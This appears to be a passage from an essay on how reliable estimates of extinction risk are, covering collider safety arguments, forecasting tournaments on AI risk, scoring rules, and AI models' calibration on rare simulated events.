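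Any further argument might be flawed too, but they reply that adding arguments can still reduce the doubt. If two independent arguments support the same conclusion and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the second term in the example falls to one in a billion. A second argument adds much less if it shares a theory or data with the first, because both can then fail together.

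Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the report's figure of 10⁻⁹ at face value, the probability is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million. This is still a hundred times the report's figure.

### How often arguments fail

To estimate P(¬A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation. For an asteroid, the theory might be Newtonian mechanics. The model applies it to the case, for example by deciding which planets' gravity to include, and the calculation turns the model into a number. The argument holds only if all three are good enough for the purpose, so

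P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

where T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation.

Theory, model and calculation have each failed in serious work. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, which was far too low because the physical theory of his day did not include radioactivity. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. They understood the theory, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric.

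Extrapolation is a common source of model error in estimates of extinction risk. In the blog post *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal extends the trend in death tolls from more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to the death of everyone, and gets a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists cause extinction within 50 years. He advises against taking the figure seriously. The trend holds over three orders of magnitude in the data and would have to hold over another seven. If it bent downwards even slightly, the probability would be at least a thousand times lower.

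Nobody has reliable statistics on calculation errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues look at other fields. Hospital staff give the wrong drug dose about 1% to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or transcription. Ord and colleagues conclude that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake in each simple calculation is not unreasonable. They also cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They treat that as a minimum for the share of flawed papers, since many flaws are not serious enough for a retraction.

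Most errors do not overturn a paper's conclusion, however. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, accidentally doubled one of the risk figures he was criticising when copying it. He corrected the error in 2015, after the legal scholar Eric Johnson asked about it, and it made no material difference to his argument. But expert review can miss even a simple mistake that does matter. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes a magnet for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, that exploded in a 2007 test. Its designers had missed a basic balance of forces, and so had the engineers who conducted four reviews.

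### The safety review at Brookhaven

In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together, the press began to ask whether the collider could destroy the Earth. The laboratory's director appointed four physicists to investigate, and by the end of September they had found no reason for delay, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

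*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised version of the report by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, covers three dangers. The collisions might make a black hole, tip empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light, or make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks that could convert all the ordinary matter around it into strange matter.

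Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on physical theory, which they thought ruled out all three disaster scenarios. They also pointed to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have caused similar collisions for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ such collisions have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, against 2 × 10¹¹ planned for RHIC, so the chance that RHIC would disturb empty space is at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. For strangelets they used the Moon, which has no protective atmosphere and has survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz used the rate at which stars explode to put the strangelet risk below 2 × 10⁻⁸ over RHIC's planned ten years.

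Kent objected to the way physicists described these limits. The first version of the Brookhaven report had described limits of about one in 10,000 and one in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive at the time, a risk of one in 10,000 amounts to 600,000 expected deaths. Even a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ amounts to 120, and Kent thought no government would have authorised a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. After his criticism, the physicists removed the phrase about a comfortable margin and wrote that they were not trying to decide what limit was acceptable.

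Kent later guessed that they had mistaken evidence against a near-certain disaster for evidence that a disaster was very unlikely. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Its survival therefore all but rules out a risk that large. But for RHIC to be safe, a disaster has to be very unlikely. If RHIC had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing one, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be about one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹, or 37%. Its survival is hardly any evidence against a risk of that size.

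All these figures are upper limits, and the true risk may be zero, as Kent thought it was if current theory is correct. He proposed that a limit should reassure people only if they would still go ahead knowing that the risk was that high. He compared the limits with British rules on nuclear waste, which allow at most a one-in-a-million yearly risk of accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Scaling that standard up to the whole population gives a maximum yearly extinction risk of about 10⁻¹⁵. Kent accepted that this may be too strict because it leaves out the benefits of research, but noted that nobody had defended RHIC by arguing that its benefits justified a risk.

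Ord and colleagues point out that the argument from exploding stars has about 30 steps. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance that the argument is flawed is about 0.3%, or 150,000 times the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ it is meant to support. Only some of those flaws would leave any real danger, but the limit is still too precise for an argument of that length. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent had already called even a one-in-a-million chance of error "far from negligible" when the question is global catastrophe.

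The safety case did have a gap, which Tegmark and Bostrom explained in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* People can only observe that their own planet has survived, because a destroyed planet has no observers. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Ord and colleagues say physicists missed this flaw for five years while RHIC was running. Tegmark and Bostrom used the ages of planets to get around the problem and put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year. Their correction may also be flawed. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* argues that the date of the Earth's formation is not evidence of how often such catastrophes happen.

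RHIC went on to produce 25 years of discoveries, which Dunlop and Fischer (2026) recount in *The many lives of RHIC*. Its safe operation is little evidence about small risks, because even with a 1% chance of disaster every year, there would have been a 78% chance of 25 safe years.

### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN, the laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), changed its main safety argument more than once, as Johnson recounts. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might do so under certain assumptions. In its 2003 review, CERN answered that any such black hole would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, a process that nobody had observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory cast doubt on it, and CERN commissioned new work.

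The new review, by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, begins with cosmic rays. More than 3 × 10²² of them with at least the LHC's energy have hit the Earth, equal to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. But any heavy particle or black hole that a cosmic ray made would start out moving fast, while one made by two beams colliding head-on would tend to be slow, so the two cases are not directly comparable. The review therefore adds several layers of argument:

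- Black holes this small should decay almost at once.
- If they did not, most would carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays made, and neither has come to any harm.
- If they were somehow both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter for billions of years or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

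Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each layer still protects us if the one before fails, but they did not think it was enough. Suppose we accepted 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, P(X|¬A) × P(¬A) would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If only one in 10,000 arguments this good contained a serious error, the probability of disaster given an error would have to be below 0.15%. They called it overly bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument, and wanted experts from outside physics to work on the question.

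I doubt that 0.15% is as bold as they suggest. They used 0.1% for the same quantity in their own opening example, and that figure gives 650 expected deaths from the LHC, which passes their test. The result depends almost entirely on P(X|¬A), which nobody knows how to estimate. Finding a hole in a safety argument does not make the disaster any more plausible than it was before anyone made the argument. Jaffe and colleagues similarly argue that the assumptions that would defeat their cosmic-ray limits would not make RHIC more likely to produce a dangerous strangelet. Someone who thinks the disaster needs several unlikely pieces of physics at once can reasonably put P(X|¬A) far below 0.15%. Someone who would accept only ten expected deaths, near the most that Kent thought people would tolerate, would need P(X|¬A) to be below 0.0015%.

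CERN avoided the question by not giving probabilities. Its chief scientific officer told *The New Yorker* in 2007 that officials were instructed to say the probability of disaster was zero, not very small. Johnson thinks this helped CERN, because people who hear a small number can multiply it by the world's population. But even a proof that disaster is impossible sets only P(X|A) to zero. The total still includes the second term, which is the probability that the argument is wrong and disaster happens.

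The remedies that Ord and colleagues suggest all lower P(¬A). Other people can repeat the calculations or reach the same result from different theories. A "red team" can try to show that the danger is real while a "blue team" assesses it objectively, and the teams can take turns criticising each other.

### When the benefit itself is tiny

Ord and colleagues correct the probability of a catastrophe. They do not go on to correct a risk difference, but the same formula can be extended to one. The probabilities of extinction with and without an action each split into two terms, and subtracting one from the other gives

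δ = P(A) δ_A + P(¬A) δ_¬A

where δ_A is the risk difference if the argument for the action is sound and δ_¬A is the risk difference if it is flawed. This assumes that taking the action does not affect whether the argument is sound.

Suppose a model shows that an action lowers extinction risk by one in a billion. There is a 0.1% chance that the model is flawed, in which case the action raises the risk by one in 100,000. Then

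δ = 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ − 0.001 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ −9 × 10⁻⁹

The action's expected harm is now nine times the benefit estimated with the model, even though the model is 99.9% likely to be right.

If the calculated benefit had been one in a thousand, the same possible harm would have offset about a hundred-thousandth of it. The table shows how much extra risk the action would have to create, if the argument is flawed, to cancel the calculated benefit.

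| Calculated benefit | 0.1% chance of a flaw | 1% chance of a flaw | 10% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | One in a million | One in 10 million | One in 110 million |
| One in a million | One in 1,000 | One in 10,000 | One in 110,000 |
| One in 41,000 | One in 41 | One in 410 | One in 4,600 |
| One in 1,000 | Near-certain extinction | One in 10 | One in 110 |

Almost any overlooked side effect could be larger than a calculated benefit of one in a billion. A benefit of one in a thousand remains positive unless the argument is quite likely to be flawed or the possible harm is very large. Benefits in the middle of the table are harder to judge. The safety project whose five steps multiplied to one in 11,000 would still be worth doing on balance if it had a 1% chance of adding 0.1 percentage points of risk by speeding up AI development. If that chance were 10%, the project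 would make extinction slightly more likely.

A tiny risk difference, unlike a tiny probability, can move in either direction, because an action can make extinction more or less likely. A flawed model may therefore have missed a benefit as well as a harm. If the possible benefits and harms are equally likely and equally large, they cancel and leave only the calculated term. Ord and colleagues use this reasoning to answer a critic who worries that their method would forbid dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping one won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to. The correction matters when there is reason to expect more harm than good, or the reverse, as with research that could also make AI more powerful.

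### When the inputs are uncertain

Even a sound argument can have uncertain inputs. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews how researchers quantify such risks. It describes two estimates of the chance that laboratory work on more dangerous flu viruses causes a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, but they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

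When an estimate is this uncertain, its mean can be far above its median. Suppose someone is 99% sure that an action lowers extinction risk by one in a billion, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it lowers the risk by one in a thousand. The median effect is one in a billion, or about eight expected lives. The mean is about one in 100,000, or 82,000 expected lives. Expected value uses the mean, so it includes the 1% chance that the action saves 8.2 million expected lives.

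Products of several uncertain numbers tend to have this shape. If the errors are independent, the product roughly follows a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. If the curve's standard deviation is σ, then

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

With a 95% range that extends a factor of 10 either side of the median, the mean is twice the median. With a factor of 100 it is 16 times the median, and with a factor of 1,000 about 500 times. These ratios no longer hold when the range reaches probabilities near 1, but most actions change extinction risk by far less than that.

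*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 contest essay, shows how much the choice of average matters. Its author asked 42 people for the probabilities of six steps that would all have to happen for an out-of-control AI to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. The author then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, because a single low answer makes the whole product small, however high the others are. The essay's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean, which is an average taken on a logarithmic scale.

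Readers replied that 1.6% is the wrong number to bet on. In about 5% of the simulations, the risk was 50% or more. Those simulations alone add at least 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points, to the overall probability, which is more than the whole 1.6%. The ordinary average of the simulations is close to 10%. One reader described a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose, where your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. On average, you would win a quarter of such bets and gain $5 per bet. The method behind the essay's headline figure gives a chance of about 9%, so you would turn the bet down. That method may be a sensible way to combine several experts' forecasts, but it does not give the probability of an event whose risk you are unsure about.

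The author answered that the choice of average mattered less than the spread, since a low risk and a high risk call for different plans. This is right, and the spread matters for δ too. Suppose safety work cuts the odds of catastrophe by a tenth. If the risk is 50%, the work lowers it by 2.6 percentage points. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, the average is still 50%, but the work lowers the risk by only about 0.1 percentage points in either case. The correct procedure is to calculate δ for each possible level of risk and then average the results. Calculating δ from the average risk would overstate it 25-fold here.

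The simulation also treated the answers to different steps as unrelated, which they rarely are. If each of two steps is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, the average product is 25% when they vary independently and 41% when they always match. titotal cites the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring how closely the stages were related.

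The mean depends so heavily on the highest values that it is only as reliable as the probabilities assigned to them. In the example of the one-in-a-thousand effect, lowering the chance of that effect from 1% to 0.1% reduces the expected number of lives saved from 82,000 to about 8,200, while the median stays at eight. The highest values usually have the least evidence behind them, so some people would shrink them towards what seemed likely beforehand, and others would refuse to choose between 1% and 0.1%.

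## How reliable forecasts of extinction are

When an action removes a share of an existing risk, the estimate of its effect is only as reliable as the forecast of that risk. For AI and engineered pandemics, the forecast is based on judgement. Informed people's forecasts of extinction by AI differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and researchers have shifted the public's answers by far more than that by asking the question differently.

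### The spread

The best-known comparison of extinction forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers wanted two groups with different claims to knowledge about humanity's future: experts in fields that bear on existential risk, and superforecasters. The 169 participants faced 172 questions, explained their forecasts to one another, and could earn money by being persuasive. Nobody can collect a prize for correctly forecasting extinction, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-range forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

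The median AI expert put the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% and 1%. Forecasts also varied widely within each group. The middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of the superforecasters from nearly zero to 1%. Seven of the 163 people who answered the question about AI gave a probability of exactly zero.

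Few participants changed their minds during four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as probability theory requires, because other careful people's disagreement is itself evidence. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody will ever prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

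The Forecasting Research Institute then recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI. The worried group, all domain experts, put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked together for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds the most. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the answer to one of the best questions would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about one point. If further questions were equally informative and did not overlap, it would take about 14 of them to halve the gap.

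The groups were much closer on a broader question over a longer period. Asked whether AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within a thousand years, the sceptics said 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when the harm would come and how bad it would be, and both matter a great deal if only people now alive count.

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts made by AI models. Its dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), takes the median of four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each model searches the web and submits a probability with a short explanation, and the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes weekly runs. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the first results with the answers the institute's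 panel of human experts gave to a similar question in May and June. Both questions concern a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population, a much lower threshold than extinction.

| Catastrophe by | AIRO | Median human expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, a fivefold difference, even though companies train them on much the same text. AIRO's figure for the next twelve months was 0.01%. The rise from 0.47% by 2030 to 6% by 2050 implies a risk of about 0.29% a year over that period, roughly 30 times the risk for the coming year. Nearly all of the forecast risk therefore falls in years too distant for anyone to have checked the models' accuracy.

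### How the question is put

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction by AI. In a follow-up, they showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn will become US president. They then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, 750,000 times lower than the percentage answer, and to 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI, 600,000 times lower.

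The format and the examples changed together, so the survey can't show which had more effect. Researchers could separate the effects by giving one group the lightning and president examples in percentages, and asking another group for odds after showing them only common events. Either change could plausibly matter. People mostly see percentages between 5% and 95%, in weather forecasts and election polls, and mostly see odds in lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1% on one form and one in a million on the other and feel they have given the same answer.

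The table shows how these differences affect the comparison with bed nets, at $5,000 a life. The last column gives the share of the total AI extinction risk that a $1 billion action would have to remove to break even. For simplicity, the table ignores that many people now alive will die of other causes before 2100.

| Forecast of extinction by AI before 2100 | Expected deaths among people now alive | Share a $1 billion action must remove |
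|---|---|---|
| AI experts, top quarter begins at 12% | 984 million | 0.02% |
| Median AI expert, 3% | 246 million | 0.08% |
| Public, asked in percentages, 2% | 164 million | 0.12% |
| Median superforecaster, 0.38% | 31 million | 0.64% |
| AI experts, bottom quarter ends at 0.25% | 20.5 million | 1% |
| Public, asked for odds, 1 in 30 million | 273 | More than the whole risk |

If the last figure is right, removing the whole risk would save only 273 expected lives, which the bed-net charities could match for about $1.4 million. If the public's other answer is right, removing it would be worth $820 billion.

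The tournament did not try the second format on experts or superforecasters. Their answers would probably have changed less, since many had already settled on a view and superforecasters are used to converting between percentages and odds. But the effect on the public was so large that even a much smaller one would matter. If asking for odds divided the median superforecaster's answer by only a thousand, the new answer would be about 1 in 260,000, and removing the whole risk would be worth about $156 million.

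### The argument against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should give forecasts of extinction by AI no weight. In their view, a government that restricts the release of AI models deprives the people who would have used them, so, unlike someone giving odds on a horse race, it should be able to explain to those people why it believes the risk is high. That explanation has to come from the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, none of which works for extinction by AI.

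One way to forecast an event is to count similar cases, as an insurer does with accidents among drivers of the same age in the same city. Statisticians call the set of similar cases a reference class. Choosing one always takes some judgement, and it is harder for more unusual events. For car accidents, different reasonable choices might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction by AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor say that we can learn nothing from these cases about whether people can build superintelligent AI or will lose control of it.

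Another way to estimate the probability is to deduce it from a theory of how the event comes about. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this works for asteroids. Astronomers know how the frequency of impacts falls as size increases, and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and how governments respond to it. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power an AI as capable as a human would need by assuming that it matches the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor call those assumptions far weaker than the ones about asteroids, and say the assumptions do not address loss of control at all.

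The remaining basis for a forecast is the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record in forecasting elections is not a reason to trust that judgement about extinction by AI, which is very different from the events on which forecasters have proved themselves. They compare it to a sudden announcement that aliens will land within a year, which nobody would believe because of the forecaster's record on elections. They also read the explanations that tournament participants gave and found no quantitative models of what happens once powerful AI exists. The participants speculated as anyone might, suggesting for example that AI would seek resources in space and so leave the Earth alone.

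The contrast with asteroids is less sharp than Narayanan and Kapoor make it. Observation supplied the frequency of asteroid impacts, but Greaves and MacAskill still had to assume that 1% of the largest impacts would cause extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, and they don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events. Their argument is strong against presenting 3% or 0.38% as a measurement, but it is a weaker reason to treat all numbers between zero and 12% as equally arbitrary, because the short history of computing rules out some of them for the next year.

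Skeptics suspect that forecasts of extinction are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting as a hobby. On most subjects, repeated wrong forecasts would expose such a bias, but forecasts of extinction can't be corrected this way.

Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that officials misread the probabilities. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

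### Scoring a forecaster of rare events

The most technical part of their case concerns scoring rules, which grade a probability once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true credence. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states f, the expected Brier score is

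p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

which is lowest when f equals p.

Suppose one forecaster gives an event 1% and another gives it one in a million.

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Log score, no event | Brier, event happens | Log score, event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| One in a million | 0.000000000001 | 0.000001 | 0.999998 | 13.8 |

If the event does not happen, the two forecasts' scores differ by at most 0.01, though the forecasts differ by a factor of 10,000. If it does happen, the Brier score still barely distinguishes them, but the log score penalizes the lower forecast heavily. A forecast of zero would get an infinite log penalty, which no later success could offset. The seven people who gave extinction by AI a probability of zero would risk that penalty.

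Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities. F always reports them, and G does too, except that G never reports a probability below 1%. The question is how many forecasts it would take to tell from their records that F is the better forecaster.

They differ only on the 1% of questions whose true probability is below 1%. Write ε for G's minimum of 0.01. Averaged over all questions, G's score is worse than F's by about

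- ε²/4, or 0.000025, with the log score
- ε³/3, or 0.00000033, with the Brier score.

Luck makes each forecaster's score vary from question to question, with a variance that Narayanan and Kapoor put at about 0.1. Over N questions, luck moves the average score by about √(0.1/N). This shrinks to the size of the gap in expected score when N is about 0.1 divided by the square of the gap, which is 160 million questions for the log score and 900 billion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor give similar figures, a hundred million and a trillion, and conclude that nobody could ever detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare events.

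That conclusion is too strong because the calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions, so that luck in one record is independent of luck in the other. If both answer the same questions, their scores are identical on 99% of them, and most of the luck cancels out. It then takes about 110,000 questions with the log score, or 80,000 with the Brier score, to be 95% confident of F's lead. Out of 100,000 such questions, about 1,000 have a true probability below 1%. Around five of those events will happen, while G's forecasts imply ten.

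Detecting overestimates takes far fewer questions if all of them concern rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. If 1% were right, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them would happen, so if none does, the forecasts already look wrong. Large overestimates are therefore easy to catch, but it is much harder to confirm that a tiny probability is small enough. Being 95% sure that events called "one in N" are no more common than that takes about 3N of them, none of which happen. That is 123,000 events for one in 41,000, the break-even reduction for a $1 billion action, and three million for one in a million.

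The events would also have to resemble extinction by AI closely enough for the forecaster's skill to carry over, and nobody has 300 such events. This part of the argument therefore depends mostly on the lack of a reference class, and the trillion questions add little to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the infinite penalty for a forecast of zero gives a forecaster who is unsure between several low probabilities reason to state one near the top of the range. They note that a proper scoring rule rewards the mean of the range, and they think the median may be closer to what people mean by a true belief. But an expected-value calculation uses the mean, so the rule rewards the right answer for that purpose.

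Reciprocal scoring judges forecasters by how well they predict one another's forecasts, so nobody has to wait for the outcome. In tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as accurate as ordinary scoring did. But it works only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and if they have no easier way to predict others' forecasts. The medians from 2022 are now public, so a participant in a future tournament could score well by copying them with small changes. The range of forecasts might then narrow even though nobody had learned anything about the risk.

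### What the settled questions showed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse, at the level of the bottom 3% of participants.

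Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, assuming nothing will change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, though there is only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that taking medians would improve forecasts of extinction, where most forecasters may share the same bias.

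The institute had hoped to learn whose extinction forecasts to trust by checking whose short-run forecasts were more accurate. The correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of long-run risk were all close to zero. Accuracy on the 38 questions therefore gives no reason to prefer either 0.38% or 3%.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that result and AI models' scores on three standard tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. But both groups overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove at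 least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did so less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026), the writer Scott Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work in other fields seem to fail there. As an example of underestimation, he cites a forecast from the summer of 2026, when the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year.

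These errors suggest that the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was too low, but perhaps not by much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If the probabilities people gave to the test results are a very rough measure of how likely they thought rapid progress was, someone who gave 9.7% would put the total risk at 2.8%, and someone who gave 24.6% would put it at 4%. The second risk is only 1.4 times the first, while the two groups' medians for extinction differ eightfold, so most of the disagreement must concern what powerful AI would do.

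### Simulated worlds with known probabilities

Nobody can learn the true probability of a rare event from a world that runs only once. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) therefore asked AI models to forecast events in computer simulations. For one part of the study, they let 15 cities develop without a player in Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. They paused each city after 20 and again after 30 game years and wrote a text report on its state and history, including past disasters. They then ran the city forward from each pause 1,000 times with different random numbers. An event that happened in 15 of those runs had a probability of about 1.5%.

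Twenty-four models answered the same questions, including 940 about events with a probability above zero and up to 5%. These events had an average probability of 1.5%, and every model overestimated it, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%, about 3 to 20 times too high. No model did better than someone who answered 5% every time. In a second game, FreeCiv, which is a strategy game, the rare events had an average probability of 2% and the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%.

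Part of this overestimation comes from how the researchers chose the questions. If nine of ten towns each have a 1% chance of a flood, the tenth has a 50% chance, and a forecaster can't tell which is which, the best forecast for each town is 5.9%, since 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. Someone who later looks only at the nine safer towns will find that the forecaster overestimated their risk about sixfold. Lee and colleagues selected the rare events by their true probability, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with incomplete information would have seemed to overestimate them.

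That can't explain everything. In Micropolis, eight of the 24 models did worse than a rule that predicted the average frequency of the same kind of event in the other cities, and in FreeCiv 15 models did. More capable models exaggerated less, and the size of the error depended on how the researchers asked. The researchers used the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could choose one, and in Micropolis they put 50 questions in each prompt. AIRO's models, which do their own research on each question, may behave differently. So dividing AIRO's 0.47% by 3 or by 20 would not correct it.

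The experiment provides no evidence about probabilities as low as one in a million. An event with a probability of one in 41,000 has about a 98% chance of never occurring in 1,000 runs. Lee and colleagues would then have recorded its probability as zero, and they excluded the 826 questions with a recorded probability of zero from the set of rare events. The experiment also involved no human forecasters. If people share the models' tendency, Narayanan and Kapoor are right to suspect that forecasts of extinction are too high. The closest evidence about people is the survey in which the public's answers depended on the format, but it does not show which answer was closer to the truth.

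In the same study, the models also erred in the opposite direction. For quantities such as a civilisation's size, Lee and colleagues asked the models for a level that the outcome should exceed only a quarter of the time. At the longest horizon, outcomes exceeded it 56% of the time, because the models had underestimated growth. They made the same mistake with historical measles outbreaks in the United States. A forecaster with both habits would overestimate the probability of a named disaster and underestimate the probability of extreme growth, and forecasting extinction by AI involves estimating both.

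Alexander reports that the best AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. In the most recent Metaculus contest, ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) describes that margin as far too small to be statistically significant. The institute cites such results as a reason to take AIRO seriously, but they are good evidence only of how well AI systems forecast the contest questions, which are settled within months.

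### Deciding without a reliable forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether governments should also make sure that their policies would help if the risk is high.

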